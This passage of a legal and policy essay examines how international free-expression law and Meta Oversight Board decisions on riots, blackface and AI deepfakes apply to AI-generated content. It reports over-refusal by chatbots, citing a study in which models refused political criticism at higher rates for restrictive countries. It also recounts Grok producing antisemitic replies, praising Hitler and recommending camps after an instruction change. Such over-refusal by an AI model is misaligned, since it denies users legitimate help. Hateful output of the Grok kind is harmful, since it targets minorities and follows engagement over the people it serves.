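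However, Kaye wanted companies to change their practices as well as their vocabulary. He asked them to assess how their products affect human rights, publish data about enforcement, allow appeals and compensate people for serious mistakes. A company would deserve some credit for doing all this, but not for only publishing a policy. Human rights law can limit what a company decides, but users would still be living under rules made by people they did not elect and cannot vote out.

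Companies may also object that they have their own expressive and business freedoms. US law gives this argument considerable support, as *Moody v. NetChoice* showed. The argument is strong against a government that tries to force a developer to produce certain answers, but much weaker against adopting the rules voluntarily. A newspaper that is legally free to print almost anything can still adopt a code of ethics, and its readers can reasonably criticise it for breaking that code.

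The thresholds for states may also be too high for a private service. The Rabat test identifies speech serious enough to be a crime, and a platform that removed only that speech would carry a lot of abuse. Wisniak (2025) argues in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* that private platforms may set stricter standards than international norms if they respect necessity, proportionality and non-discrimination. Kaye took a similar view, saying that a company that wants to ban the use of a slur by itself, where a state could not, should explain the difference in advance. He thought the six Rabat factors should carry weight in such decisions, though companies need not apply them as a criminal court would.

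This makes the standards more practical for companies but less strict. The Article 19 test then serves mostly to justify a rule, and companies with different rules can all claim to have passed it.

Some critics fear that the standards would lead companies to remove too much. The Cato Institute, a libertarian US think tank, warns that telling businesses to "respect" a supposed right to be free of hate speech could support banning a wide range of speech. But the Guiding Principles cover all the rights in the Covenant, so a company that applied Article 20 and ignored Article 19 would not be following them.

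Others want a firm minimum. In a chapter of *Countering online hate speech* written with Lottie Lane, Nave (2025) argues that platforms operating in Europe should at least align their terms with the European definition of criminal hate speech. That would settle which speech a platform must prohibit, but not how much more it may prohibit. People can expect the same body of law to produce both too little removal and too much, which is some evidence for Douek's point about indeterminacy.

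### Removing a post and refusing a request

These debates were about platforms, which mostly decide what to do with words that somebody has already written. When a platform removes a post, its author loses the audience. A chatbot often refuses a request before any text exists, so the user instead loses help with writing it or an answer to a question. Aswad argues for protecting AI output but does not settle whether such a refusal interferes with the user's freedom.

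There is a good argument that a chatbot's refusal does not restrict the user's freedom of expression. The user can still write the text, look the information up, or try another chatbot. No company has to offer a chatbot, and it seems odd that a chatbot that refuses some requests could leave someone with less freedom of expression than no chatbot at all. A speechwriter who turns down a client has not censored the client, and the right to seek information is not usually a right to get it from a particular business.

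One reply is that the Guiding Principles expressly count omissions among a business's activities, but an omission still has to harm someone's rights. A better reply is that having no chatbot is the wrong comparison, because people can come to depend on one. A town need not have a private library, but if its only one withholds every book that criticises the mayor, readers have a reasonable complaint. They may have stopped buying newspapers because the library was there. Some people depend on a chatbot more than others. If it refuses to draft a complaint, a fluent writer loses twenty minutes, while someone who has to complain in a language they barely write may not be able to send anything.

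The seriousness of a refusal therefore depends heavily on what substitutes are available. Little is lost if one of a dozen independent chatbots won't write satire, but if one company supplies nearly everyone, its refusals can have nearly the same effect as a public ban. Kaye made a similar point about platforms, whose restrictions can amount to public silencing where they are the main means of expression. However, the number of companies is an imperfect measure of choice, because competitors may all refuse the same things.

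Users may have less choice than the number of AI products suggests. A bank's assistant, a writing app and a search tool may all use the same underlying model, so a user who switches between them may get the same refusal each time. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) warns that a restriction in such a model can carry over into every product built on it, and that the businesses building those products may struggle to override it.

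The Board tested ten models from six companies. On average, they refused 34% of requests for flyers and poems criticising leaders or governments in countries that restrict speech, compared with 14% for more permissive countries. The difference is worrying, but the averages do not show that users had no other model to turn to. With an average refusal rate of 34%, all ten models can have refused the same request in at most about a third of cases, so at least one would have helped with the rest. This is little help to someone who uses a single product and does not know which model it runs on, or that another would have answered.

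It therefore makes sense to treat refusals as a possible interference, but to require less justification for them when substitutes are available. Most refusals will need less justification than removing a post would. A refusal needs more when it is hard to get around, when it is hidden behind an evasive answer, or when it applies to only one side of a dispute. If a government pressed the company to refuse, the government must itself meet Article 19(3), however mild the refusal.

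Principle 19 helps to decide which company is responsible. The Oversight Board relies on it to argue that developers should address harm that arises through their clients' products. A developer is more directly responsible when its own fine-tuning causes the model to refuse, and it should then correct the refusal. If an employer builds a staff chatbot and instructs it not to answer questions about trade unions, the employer causes the refusal. But the developer can forbid such instructions in its terms of use, and under Principle 19 it should use that influence.

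## How has Meta's Oversight Board used the Rabat test?

In its cases, the Oversight Board has had to decide how far a company should follow a test designed for criminal law. Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals process can appeal to the Board if Meta removed their post or left up a post they had reported. Meta can also refer cases. Panels of five members prepare the decisions, and a majority of the full Board must approve them. The Oversight Board's *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024) describes the Board's rulings on content as binding unless carrying them out could break the law. The Board also recommends changes to Meta's rules. Meta has to respond to these recommendations but does not have to accept them.

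In a typical decision, the Board first considers whether the post broke Meta's own rules, then applies the three-part test from Article 19(3) to assess Meta's human rights responsibilities. It uses the six Rabat factors only in the last part of that test, necessity and proportionality, to help judge how dangerous the post was and whether a milder measure would have been enough. Experts wrote the Rabat test for criminal trials, where the speaker has much more at stake than a user does in a Board decision.

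### Three posts from the 2024 riots

The Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025) applies the Rabat test to two images that were probably made with AI. In July 2024 a seventeen-year-old killed three girls at a dance workshop in Southport, England. False rumours that he was a Muslim asylum seeker spread online, and anti-immigrant protests followed in 28 cities and towns. Many became riots, in which people attacked the police, a mosque and a hotel housing asylum seekers.

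The Board considered three Facebook posts from that period:

- a text that called for people to smash mosques and set fire to buildings where migrants lived;
- an image of a giant white man in a Union Jack T-shirt chasing smaller Muslim men, with the time and place of a protest in Newcastle, the hashtag "EnoughIsEnough" and the caption "Here we go again";
- an image of four Muslim men, one holding a knife, chasing a crying toddler past the Houses of Parliament while a plane flew towards Big Ben.

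Other users reported all three posts. Meta's automated systems left them up, and no human reviewed them until the Board selected the cases. Meta then removed the text post but defended leaving both images up. It argued that the giant man image invited people to a gathering without threatening anyone, and that the other image referred to the man falsely accused of the Southport attack, not to Muslims in general.

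The Board rejected both arguments. It read the caption, the picture and the details of the protest together as a call to continue the violence, and noted that people had used the hashtag to organise earlier riots. The other image showed four men, a small boy, London and an apparent reference to the 9/11 attacks, whereas the Southport attacker had acted alone and his victims were girls. The Board concluded that the image portrayed Muslims as a group as violent criminals.

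On legality, the Board criticised Meta for not making clear to users that its ban on violent threats also covered threats against places. It accepted the rules' aims of protecting public order and the rights of others. It then applied the Rabat factors.

The Board gave the most weight to context. Violence was spreading, influential accounts were amplifying false claims, and a protest outside the Southport mosque had already turned violent. On content and form, the Board found that people would clearly understand all three posts as encouragement to join the riots, either directly or through dehumanising language and imagery. The giant man post contained no explicit written call to violence, but the Board did not require one.

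The Board dealt with speaker, intent and extent in a single paragraph. Two of the posts had more than 1,000 views and the third had fewer, so their known reach was small. The Board relied heavily on how far they might have spread, reasoning that during such severe disorder even a post by someone without influence could go viral and do great harm. It added that the toddler image carried the logo of a prominent account with a record of spreading false claims about immigrants.

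The Board made no separate finding on intent, although the Rabat Plan requires intent for the crime of incitement. None of the people who posted the content responded to the Board's invitation to make a statement. The wording of the text post makes its intent obvious, but it is harder to infer what someone meant by reposting an image from another account.

On likelihood and imminence, the Board found a significant chance that a single hateful post would incite further violence, and it concluded that only removal would have been enough. This is convincing for the first two posts but less so for the toddler image, which did not propose a time, a place or an act. When applying Meta's own rules, the Board had classified that image as an allegation of criminality against Muslims, not as a threat or a call to violence. It would have helped if the Board had separately explained why a label or reduced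 distribution would have failed for this image.

The Board overturned Meta's original decisions on all three posts and required it to remove the two images. The images were probably made with an AI tool, but the Board said that automatic generation does not change whether an image breaks the rules, though it expected AI tools to make hateful images much more common. Applying the same rules however an image was made works for a platform, because someone has always chosen to post the image.

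### A video that a state could not have banned

The Oversight Board's 2021 decision *Depiction of Zwarte Piet* concerned a 17-second video shared by a user in the Netherlands. It showed a child meeting Sinterklaas, the Dutch Saint Nicholas, and two adults dressed as his servant Zwarte Piet, or "Black Pete", with their faces painted black. The video had fewer than 1,000 views. Facebook removed it under a rule against blackface it had announced in August 2020. The Board accepted that the user had sincerely wanted to share a family celebration, but a majority upheld the removal.

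The Board did not go through the six factors one by one in this decision, but the video would clearly have fallen short of the threshold they set for a crime. The user did not intend to incite anyone, the audience was small, and there was no sign that the video would lead to an imminent attack. The Board acknowledged that a state could not impose a general ban on blackface. It placed the video in the Rabat Plan's category of expression that may raise concerns about tolerance and respect but should not carry legal sanctions.

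The majority still thought Facebook could remove it. They relied on Kaye's view that a company may set a stricter rule than a state could if it explains the difference in advance. Facebook had announced its rule publicly and released a video in Dutch about the rule's effect on Zwarte Piet before the festival.

The majority argued that an accumulation of degrading caricatures on Facebook would create a discriminatory environment for Black people and make violence against them more likely to be tolerated. They cited the UN committee on racial discrimination, which had connected the figure to structural racism, and the Dutch Ombudsman for Children, who had found that it could contribute to bullying. They also cited reports of Black children who were afraid to go to school during the festival.

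The majority rejected warning screens and labels because the images would still accumulate. They also thought judging each user's intent would create too much uncertainty at Facebook's scale. The rule had exceptions for posts that condemned blackface or raised awareness of it, and Facebook could allow newsworthy images. The user could still share a version of the celebration without blackface.

The minority considered the rule too broad. They accepted that the evidence was relevant but did not think it showed precisely how a video like this one caused the harm Facebook wanted to prevent. They thought a rule based on cumulative harm was hard to distinguish from one that protects people from feeling offended, which the whole Board agreed is not a legitimate aim. They also worried that Facebook was interfering in Dutch society's own debate.

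The minority's argument about causation is strong. The Human Rights Committee requires a state to show a direct and immediate connection between expression and a threat, and the majority did not hold Facebook to that standard. Much of the majority's evidence concerned the tradition as a whole and did little to show what videos on Facebook added to it. But a company that had to show a direct link between one post and one injury could do almost nothing about abuse that harms people through repetition.

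### How much the criminal threshold constrains a company

Overall, the Board's decisions use the Rabat factors as a guide and do not hold a company to the criminal threshold. A company has a strong reason to remove a post when the factors indicate that violence is likely and imminent. It may still remove a post that falls short of this, but it should have published the rule and its reasons, have evidence of harm beyond offence, and be able to say why milder measures would not work.

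This makes the factors more useful for justifying removal than for preventing it. Cumulative harm is not one of the six Rabat factors, and a company could in principle invoke it against almost any stereotype that people repeat often enough. The quality of the evidence limits this argument. The majority in *Depiction of Zwarte Piet* could cite several independent bodies that had studied the same figure in the same country, but a company will not usually have such evidence for an ordinary insulting joke.

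Article 19 is the main limit on removing political speech. The majority in the Dutch case pointed out that the video was private and did not concern a public issue. The Oversight Board's 2026 study of language models lists cases in which the Board protected a video criticising Colombia's president and an Iranian protest slogan that people often use to mean "down with Khamenei". The Board also defended a post that figuratively expressed dislike of Japan's prime minister. A company that followed these decisions would need much better reasons to remove an attack on a government than to remove a degrading caricature.

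### Consistency and dissent

The Board builds on its earlier decisions. In a later case, it listed *Depiction of Zwarte Piet* among the most relevant precedents and repeated that decision's reasoning about cumulative harm. It also does this in immigration cases. In *Posts Supporting UK Riots*, it recalled that it had protected a politician's controversial comments on demographic change because they contained neither directly dehumanising language nor a call for violence.

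The Board applies the six factors less consistently. The riots decision covers all six but merges three of them, while the Dutch decision uses the Rabat Plan only to classify the speech. The Board also has not assigned weights to the factors, so a company can learn from the Board's decisions which facts matter but will often struggle to predict the result.

Board members have disagreed about how to read a post. The Oversight Board's September 2026 decision *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* concerned a fake video in which a Scottish councillor appeared to say that refugees were welcome even if they committed rape. The majority found that the video accused refugees as a group of serious crimes. A minority thought it attacked the councillor's supposed opinions, and wanted a higher threshold for removing political speech. The Board recorded no dissent in the riots decision.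 Two split decisions are too few to establish a pattern, but it is not surprising that members disagree more when nobody is calling for violence.

These dissents are useful to other companies. A developer that wants its model to refuse all blackface caricatures can cite the majority in the Dutch case, but it should be able to answer the minority's objection that some uses are harmless.

### What Meta does with the Board's advice

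Meta complies with rulings on particular posts much more readily than it changes its rules. The Oversight Board says in its five-year report, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, that Meta has kept its promise to honour those rulings. After the riots decision, Meta agreed to remove the two images within seven days. It was more cautious about the Board's five recommendations. In its *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024, updated June 2025), Meta classed four as "assessing feasibility" and one as "implementing in part".

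The recommendation that Meta accepted in part was to have in-house reviewers guide other moderators during a crisis. Meta said it would continue to use an existing internal framework for this, so it is hard to count the recommendation as implemented.

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 317 recommendations since 2021 and reports that 74% are implemented, in progress or described by Meta as work it already does. The five-year report says Meta has "implemented 75%" of more than 300. If the two figures measure the same thing, the five-year report overstates what Meta has finished.

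Many of the Board's recommendations to Meta remain open. Turner (2026) reports in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. The contents page of the report's appendix lists 89 by current status: 21 complete, 49 in progress, 17 long term and two on which Meta plans no further updates. These 89 are probably the ones Meta was still tracking, so they do not give a completion rate for all 326.

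Some of the Board's recommendations have changed Meta's rules. In June 2021, following a recommendation in the Dutch case, the company added a fuller definition of hate speech to its policy, according to Facebook's *Oversight Board Selects Case on Depiction of Zwarte Piet* (2021). The Board's advice after Brazil's 2022 election, that Meta develop and share measures of how well its election work succeeded, has had less effect. Exame's *Comitê da Meta diz estar preocupado com 'falhas recorrentes'* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Board complained that Meta still had no such public measures.

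### The January 2025 changes

On 7 January 2025, Meta relaxed its hate speech policy and renamed it the Hateful Conduct policy. The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that Meta dropped its restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill and referring to women as property. It also stopped scanning proactively for less severe violations. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the earlier approach had produced too many mistakes and too much censorship, but the company gave no data on error rates.

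The Board responded in April 2025 with a group of decisions, including the riots case, and 17 recommendations related to the overhaul. It objected that Meta had announced the changes hastily, outside its normal procedure, and without publishing any assessment of their effect on human rights. Under the guidance for moderators, users could write that members of a group "murder" but could not call them "murderers". The Board criticised this distinction as likely to confuse people and make enforcement look arbitrary.

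Most of these objections rest on the UN Guiding Principles, which ask companies to investigate how their decisions affect human rights. The Rabat test is less useful for challenging a relaxation of the rules. Calling gay people mentally ill is degrading, but on its own it would rarely amount to incitement, and Article 20 does not mention sexual orientation. By allowing more of this speech, Meta arguably moved closer to the rules that a state would have to follow. The Board could criticise how Meta made the change and still overturn decisions on individual posts, but it could not restore the old policy.

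### Funding and remit

The Board depends on Meta for funding. CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028* reports that the company agreed in May 2026 to provide a further $13 million for the Board's work through 2028. In 2024, Meta had committed at least $30 million a year for three years. The new sum is less than half of what it committed for a single year, so the Board may have to shrink unless its trust has reserves. According to Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*, the technology newsletter Platformer had reported a month earlier that Meta was considering abandoning the Board. The trust protects the Board from interference in particular cases, but it cannot make Meta renew the funding.

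The Board has also begun to review how Meta disables whole accounts. LatestLY's *Meta Oversight Board Criticises Opaque Account Suspension Process* reports that in its first such decision, in June 2026, the Board upheld a permanent ban on an Instagram account that had repeatedly threatened and abused a journalist. In December 2026, the Board announced another account case in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). That account had Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders in its profile picture and a racial slur in its name. Banning an account is harder to justify as proportionate than removing a single post, because it also prevents the owner from posting lawful content there in future.

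The Board's study of language models goes beyond this remit, because the Board has no authority to order Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI or xAI to change what their models refuse.

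## What has the Oversight Board decided about AI-generated media?

Since 2024, the Oversight Board has ruled on fake images, recordings and videos that people posted on Meta's platforms. Few of these posts incited anyone, so the Rabat factors rarely matter in these decisions. The Board has mostly had to decide whether Meta may restrict a post because it is fake, and how far Meta should protect the person it depicts.

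### The altered video of President Biden

The earliest of these cases did not involve AI. Someone had edited a video of Joe Biden, then the US president, to make it look as though he was touching his adult granddaughter's chest inappropriately. The caption called him a paedophile. In February 2024 the Oversight Board upheld Meta's decision to leave the video up. Meta's rule on manipulated media covered only videos made with AI that showed people saying things they had not said. This video was edited without AI and showed Biden doing something he had not done.

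The rule made little sense, because ordinary editing can mislead people as well as AI can. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs new rules for AI-generated content* (2026) reports that the Board had twice called Meta's rules on manipulated media "incoherent".

In the Biden decision, the Board also said that preventing people from being misled is not, "in and of itself, a legitimate reason" to restrict expression, a principle it still uses. This follows from Article 19(3), which does not list truth among the aims that can justify a restriction. A company therefore has to identify some further harm to remove a false video, such as violence or damage to another person's rights.

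### Meta's three labels

Meta can leave a fake up and label it. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, a decision from March 2026, describes three labels:

- **AI Info** appears automatically when Meta detects the standard signals that many AI tools embed in image files, or when users disclose that they are uploading AI-generated content.
- **High Risk** is for digitally created or altered content that is especially likely to seriously mislead people about an issue of public concern.
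- **High Risk AI** is for content that meets the same conditions and shows reliable signs of having come from AI.

Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply the two High Risk labels, and only after a person has reviewed the content. None of the labels automatically reduces a post's reach, but people who try to reshare a labeled post may see a pop-up, which could discourage some of them from sharing it.

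A 2025 case about an alleged phone call to rig elections in Iraqi Kurdistan revealed a large gap in this system. Meta could automatically detect and label AI content only in still images. For audio and video, it relied on users to disclose their use of AI, which is a poor way to catch anyone who intends to deceive.

The Board then considered the labels in a case about a protest video with added chants supporting Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* reports that about 100,000 users saw it. Meta's systems made it less visible outside the United States, but fact-checkers never reviewed it because they had too many posts in their queue. The Board agreed with Meta that the video could stay up but said it should have carried a High Risk label.

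### The fake video from Haifa

On 13 June 2025, Israel launched air strikes on Iran, which responded by firing hundreds of missiles at Israeli cities. Two days later, a Facebook page that claimed to be a news source posted a video of ruined buildings and smoke with the text "Live now – Haifa Towards Down". The page had 161,000 followers, and the person who posted the video was in the Philippines. The news agency AFP found that a very similar video from TikTok was AI-generated. The post received more than 700,000 views, although several commenters pointed out that it was fake.

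Six users reported the video nine times in total, but Meta's automated systems never sent it to a human reviewer. An automated tool put it in the fact-checkers' queue on the day it appeared, but no fact-checker reviewed it. One of the six users appealed to the Board, complaining that Meta allowed "terrorism acts", apparently without realising that the video was fake.

Meta told the Board that the video did not break its misinformation rules because it did not directly contribute to a risk of imminent physical harm. Meta also said it did not label the post because too much time had passed for a label to be relevant by the time its policy team looked at the video.

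The Board agreed that Meta did not have to remove the video. The video exaggerated the damage and probably distressed people who believed it, but it was unlikely to make Israeli civilians attack anyone or to affect their government's response. However, the Board objected that Meta had not assessed the danger itself and had relied on the fact that none of its outside partners had flagged the post.

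In its Article 19 analysis, the Board found problems with legality. The only detailed public description of the three labels was in the Board's own decisions. Under Meta's rules, users who failed to disclose AI content could also face penalties, but the rules did not specify them. Meta told the Board that it imposes penalties only after repeated failures and may limit a post's distribution or temporarily suspend some account features.

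In assessing necessity, the Board considered that the page had posed as a news outlet during a war, when civilians urgently needed reliable information. It also noted how quickly such fakes were spreading between platforms and how much their creators could gain from the attention. It concluded that Meta should have applied a High Risk AI label, which would have been much less intrusive than removal.

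The reasoning about legitimate aim is less clear. The Board repeated its principle from the Biden case and identified preventing imminent violence or physical harm as a legitimate aim of Meta's misinformation rules. It found that this video was unlikely to cause such harm, but still required a label because the video could mislead the public. The best explanation is that a label barely restricts the person who posted the video and helps viewers exercise their own right to seek and receive information under Article 19(2).

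This explanation works less well once a label affects how many people see a post. Some Board members thought a label alone was not enough for a fake like this one and wanted Meta to demote it or stop recommending it. Either step would reduce the poster's audience, so it would need a stronger justification.

The decision had little effect on the post itself because the Board's questions about the page had already led Meta to investigate and disable three accounts linked to it, which removed the page and the video. Until then, the page had been eligible to earn money through a Meta programme. The Board found other copies of the video on Meta's platforms weeks after the original post, none of them labelled.

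### Fake videos of politicians

The Board closed a case about a political video posted before an election without issuing a ruling. On 4 November 2025, a Facebook page posted an apparently AI-generated video of Péter Magyar, then Hungary's main opposition leader. According to the Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026), it showed him angrily complaining about automated campaign calls. The video had more than 100,000 views, and 209 users reported it. On 12 May 2026, when Magyar was already prime minister, the Board closed the case because the user had deleted the video.

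Meta had told the Board that the video would not have merited a label because the April 2026 election was still months away and the video seemed to be a joke. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network disagreed on both points in its comment to the Board (EFCSN, 2026). It argued that Meta should label content whenever there is a reasonable risk that it could deceive a significant part of the public, however far off the next election is. It also said that the video was really about a leak of 200,000 party supporters' personal data, one of the main news stories at the time. The objection about timing is convincing because voters form their opinions of a politician over many months.

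In September 2026, the Board ordered Meta to remove the fake video of the Scottish councillor as hate speech against refugees. The Board also considered what Meta should have done if the video had not been hate speech. A majority would have left it up with a High Risk AI label. One minority thought an AI Info label would have been enough, and another would have removed the video, partly because Meta applies so few AI labels in practice.

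The argument for removal has some force under Article 19(3), because a milder measure is an alternative only if it works. But accepting it would let a company justify removing more speech by neglecting to apply its own labels. Requiring the company to label more content, as the majority proposed, is a better response.

TechCentral.ie's *Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security* reports that the Board made nine recommendations in the councillor case, including that Meta show content with a High Risk label lower in users' feeds. In March only some members had called for demotion, but by September the Board itself recommended it. The Board therefore needs to identify a harm beyond deception when it asks for such a label. In the councillor's case it could point to harm to her reputation, but the Haifa video is more difficult because it did not falsely depict any identifiable person.

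### Why sexual deepfakes come down

The Board handles sexual fakes differently. In July 2024 it decided two cases together. In one, a user had posted an AI-manipulated image of a nude woman who resembled an Indian public figure, as Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes. The other involved an image of a female American public figure. Meta had left up the first image and removed the second. The Board decided that both should come down, according to its *New Decision Addresses Meta’s Rules on Non-Consensual Deepfake Intimate Images*.

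The Board also asked Meta to replace "derogatory" with "non-consensual" in its ban on "derogatory sexualized photoshop" and to move the ban to its rules on sexual exploitation. The main issue would then be whether the woman had agreed to the image. Deception matters much less, because people can use such an image to humiliate her even when they know it is fake. A label does not prevent that harm, so removal is easier to justify as necessary to protect the rights of others.

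In June 2026 the Oversight Board extended this reasoning to women who are not public figures. *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* concerned an eight-second Instagram video of a woman adjusting her dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. A user told the Board that the video was AI-generated and impersonated a friend without her consent. Meta restricted the video to adults but left it up, saying it had no indication that the woman was a real person. Meta said it would have removed the video if she had reported it herself, but according to the user who appealed, the woman had already closed her account.

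The Board ordered Meta to remove the video and said that Meta should treat AI-generated sexualised impersonation as non-consensual by default. This presumption is sensible because an AI model can make an intimate video of a woman without her knowing, whereas she may have agreed to share a genuine one. However, the presumption helps only if Meta can tell that the video is artificial and shows a real person. Here, the main evidence was what the friend had said, and the Board itself described the video as "reportedly" AI-generated. The Board therefore also recommended letting people choose trusted friends or relatives who can report such content for them.

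The Board may also order the removal of a fake that isn't sexual. On the same day as its decision about the councillor, it ruled on an altered interview with a young woman who volunteered for a women's health campaign. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) explains that the video showed her claiming an official health role and giving advice about eating while she ate junk food. Meta had left the video up because its rule on unwanted manipulated images did not cover invented conduct. The Board found that the video broke the rules on bullying and harassment. It was one of a series of fakes mocking her, some of which had tens of millions of views.

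The Board wants Meta to extend its rule to fakes that show private individuals saying or doing things they did not say or do. In the councillor's case, the bullying rules did not require removal because they protect elected officials less. This fits the Human Rights Committee's view that politicians must accept more criticism than others. But many people who campaign on public issues are neither politicians nor entirely private, so a broader rule would need to define whom it protects.

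### Meta's response

Meta said it "welcomed" the Haifa decision and promised to act on identical content in the same context where technically and operationally possible. It had 60 days to respond formally to the Board's seven recommendations, which included a separate set of rules for AI content, wider use of the High Risk labels and better detection tools. Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS, a human rights organisation, said that Meta's response would determine whether the ruling had any real effect.

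Bell (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*, reports that Meta has not agreed to many of the Board's recommendations on labelling. Meta complies faster with rulings on particular posts, as it has in earlier cases. The Standard's *Oversight Board blasts 'inadequate' Meta safeguards for AI deepfakes* reports that Meta promised to carry out the two September rulings within seven days.

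### Do labels and provenance data work?

The labels the Board prefers rely partly on provenance data, which records a file's origin and any edits. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group with Meta on its steering committee, has developed a standard for this data. Its Content Credentials store the data in the file's metadata, and a platform can use it to label the file.

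The system still has serious gaps. Some AI tools do not attach the metadata, and users can easily remove it before posting. The Oversight Board cites a study that found Content Credentials and proper labels on only some of the images and videos made with Meta's own AI tools. When the sexualised Instagram video appeared in September 2025, Meta was not detecting this metadata in videos at scale.

EFCSN considers provenance standards worth adopting but says it knows of no technology that can reliably detect and label AI content. During the Hungarian campaign, fact-checkers also saw creators disclose AI use at the end of long captions, where people who did not click "see more" would miss it.

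Much less is known about whether labels change what people believe. The Board said a label would reduce the Haifa video's impact but cited no measurement of this. It asked Meta to report how many High Risk labels it applies and how well its detection tools perform, but not whether people who see a label are less likely to be deceived. Kaye advised companies to demonstrate that their chosen measures work, which for labels would require testing them on users.

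Labels could also mislead people. If most fakes have no label, people may take a missing label as a sign that a video is genuine. Even an accurate label can give the wrong impression. During the war, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. The attack had happened, but forensic analysis later found that the video was probably AI-generated. An AI label would have correctly described how the video was made, but some viewers might have concluded that there had been no attack.

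Fact-checkers can explain such distinctions, and outside the United States their ratings can also lead Meta to reduce a post's distribution. Meta announced the end of its US fact-checking programme in January 2025. In September 2026, it said it was testing Community Notes, which lets users add corrections to posts, in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries. The Board urged Meta not to replace professional fact-checkers there.

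### What applies when a model generates the content

The principle from the Biden case can apply before anything is published. Before making its model refuse to create a realistic video of a bombed city, a developer should identify some harm beyond the risk that someone might mistake the video for news, since film-makers and emergency planners have good reasons to want one.

The High Risk labels mostly depend on how content is published. The Haifa video was deceptive largely because a supposed news page presented it as live footage during a war, and a video generator usually has no information about how someone will use its output. A request to put the words "Live now – Haifa" on the video would give it more evidence of the intended use. The generator could then leave out the caption or add a visible AI mark, either of which would restrict the user less than refusing to make the video.

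The best time to add provenance data is when a tool generates the content, because its artificial origin is then certain. The Board asked Meta to attach Content Credentials and invisible watermarks to everything its AI tools create. This places little burden on users, as long as the data identifies the tool and not the person, who may be an anonymous critic of a government. Provenance data is much less useful for a chatbot's written answers, because the metadata is lost when someone copies and pastes the text.

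The rule on consent also works well when a model is asked to generate an image. If a user uploads a photograph of a woman and asks a model to undress her, the model can recognise a sexual request about what appears to be a real person, and the image would be considered non-consensual under the Board's presumption. Refusing prevents harm that later removal cannot fully undo. In its June decision, the Oversight Board called on Meta and other developers to build safeguards into their systems, and noted that the European Union had agreed to prohibit AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate content.

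The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* would require consent for any AI-generated likeness of a real person, including a public figure. This goes too far for political content, because a president could block every unflattering AI cartoon of himself by withholding consent. The Board did not consider the councillor's lack of consent enough to justify removal, and a developer should likewise limit a general consent rule to sexual content.

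Demotion, fact-checking and pop-ups that discourage resharing all require a published post, but action against abusive accounts doesn't. In the Haifa case, the Board thought Meta could have prevented harm by investigating the page's behaviour earlier. A developer can similarly look at an account's pattern of requests. If one account requests dozens of videos ridiculing the same health volunteer, that pattern is better evidence of harassment than any single request.

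## Whose intent counts when a model writes the text?

Under the Rabat Plan, a statement is criminal incitement only if the speaker meant to incite. When a language model writes the statement, one person may have requested it, a company trained the model, and the model generated the words without any purpose of its own. An account's pattern of requests is evidence of what its owner is trying to do.

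### Intent and standing in the Rabat Plan

According to OHCHR's *Rabat Plan of Action* (2013), Article 20 "anticipates intent". The 2012 version used the stronger word "requires". The change makes little practical difference because both versions exclude negligence and recklessness (knowingly taking a risk). Someone who publishes an article to attract readers, knowing it may lead a crowd to attack a minority, does not commit incitement under Article 20 unless they also want to turn readers against the group.

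The experts required intent because the treaty prohibits "advocacy" and "incitement", which involve more than circulating material. Incitement also requires a speaker, a target group and an audience whom the speaker tries to turn against that group. The intent requirement protects librarians, historians and journalists who reproduce hateful texts without aiming to stir up hatred.

The speaker's standing is a separate factor from intent because it mostly affects the words' likely effect. A revered preacher and an unknown speaker may have the same intent, but the preacher's audience is more likely to act.

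People may trust a model because it has often been right, even though it has no congregation as a preacher does. Czopek (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes how X users tag the chatbot Grok under other people's posts to ask whether a claim is accurate. If people use a system to settle arguments, its hateful answers may influence them more than a stranger's would.

Readers' trust in an AI system matters only when they know the system wrote the text. If someone prints a leaflet written by a chatbot under the name of a residents' association, the neighbours will judge it by the association's reputation. A system's standing also cannot make up for missing intent, because a speaker can be believed without wanting to incite anyone.

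### A leaflet and the Grok posts

Suppose a man asks a model for a leaflet urging his neighbours to attack the homes of Roma families on Saturday night. He names the street and asks for text that will make people angry enough to come, so his purpose is obvious.

It is much less obvious whose purpose, if anyone's, was behind Grok's posts of 8 July 2025. An X account using the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in a flood at a Texas summer camp "future fascists". Czopek reports that Grok's replies linked surnames like Steinberg to anti-white activism. A user then asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, and Grok answered Adolf Hitler. When another user asked why, the reply recommended rounding people up, stripping them of their rights and putting them in camps. Grok also called itself "MechaHitler".

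xAI, the company that developed Grok, apologised and published an explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update had accidentally restored old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI blamed three lines in particular. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. As a result, xAI said, Grok had put engagement above its core values and reinforced hate speech that users had already posted in the thread.

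This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Stieffatre reports in *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* that Grok had already produced conspiracy theories about Jews controlling the media over the preceding weekend, before the update. Czopek also reports that xAI changed Grok's public instructions that weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

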